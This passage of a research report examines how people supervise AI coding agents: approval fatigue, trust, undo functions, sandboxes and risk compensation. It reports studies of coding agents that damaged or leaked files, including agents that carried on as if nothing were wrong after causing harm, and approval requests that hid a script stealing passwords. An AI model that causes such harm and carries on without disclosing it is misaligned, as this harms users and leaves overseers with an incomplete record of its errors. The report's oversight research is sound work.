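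Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of agents erodes the abilities needed to supervise them, though they draw mainly on research into earlier automation and other uses of AI. If they are right, rest alone would not restore careful checking, as it might if fatigue were the only cause.

**Justified trust** means approving an action because the agent has a good record with that kind of action. In the survey, 57.0% of respondents were more willing to grant a request if experience or reputation led them to trust the tool or its maker. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets the automatic reviewer handle all his own coding but returns to manual review when the work affects other teams. His choice looks more like a judgment about risk than a reflex, though the example comes from a customer story that Anthropic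 chose to publish.

Users may not see all of an agent's errors, so they may base their trust in it on an incomplete record. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports in which coding agents had damaged or leaked files, or had a flaw that could let them do so. The agent carried on as if nothing were wrong in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known. Users noticed the harm at once in 83% of the cases where this was known, but that figure is probably too high for agent errors in general, because people can't report harm they never discover.

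User approval played a part in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, users had allowed actions to run without asking them first, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run an ordinary build command may not show that the build will also run a hidden script that reads the user's passwords. Even an alert, sceptical user might have no way to see the problem.

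These reports show how harm happens but not how often, because they don't count the approvals that went well. They therefore can't show whether people who let actions run automatically suffer more damage per action than people who review each request.

### Whether a safety net makes people less careful

If people know they can undo a mistake, they may check less. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) compares easy undo to moral hazard, in which people take more risks because someone else bears the consequences. It also mentions risk compensation, the much-debated idea that people with seat belts and better brakes drive less carefully. The paper does not test its argument on users.

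No published experiment seems to have randomly given some people an undo function, a sandbox (a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach) or an automatic reviewer, and then measured how carefully they checked. Yan's experiment comes closest. People with model review approved slightly more overreach than people who approved every action themselves, but they also received fewer requests, so the smaller workload could explain any difference, as could reassurance. An approval also doesn't show how carefully someone read the request.

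In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% said they were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, and three interviewees said they pay less attention there. But people may use isolated environments for different kinds of work, and approving more requests may be sensible when less can go wrong.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them, and tested it with agents. The agents detected and reversed hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks. In the other three, the harmful changes seemed to serve the task, so the user would have to catch them in a final review. The tests do not show whether users would catch them. A final review also brings back the problem of checking finished work, where programmers left most silent defects unfixed.

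People who check less can still lose less if they can undo mistakes. Suppose that without undo, people miss 40% of errors and each missed error costs $100, for an average loss of $40 per error. With undo, they check less and miss 80%, but each missed error costs only $20 to repair, so the average loss falls to $16. On the cost-benefit account, they are right to check less because each missed error costs less.

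People who can undo an assistant's actions may also become less careful about errors that undo can't fix. Undo can restore a deleted file, but it can't make a stolen password secret again, and it helps only if someone notices the damage in time. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether users had recovered from the harm, 23% ended in total loss and another 17% in partial loss.

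An experiment could test for this by giving everyone the same agent and requests, only a few of them bad, and randomly choosing who gets the safeguard. Some of the bad actions should be reversible and others permanent. The researchers would need to record which details people open before deciding, what they approve, and how much damage remains at the end. People with undo would be using it well if they checked less only when an action was reversible. But if they also checked less before permanent actions, the safeguard could increase the harm it was meant to prevent.
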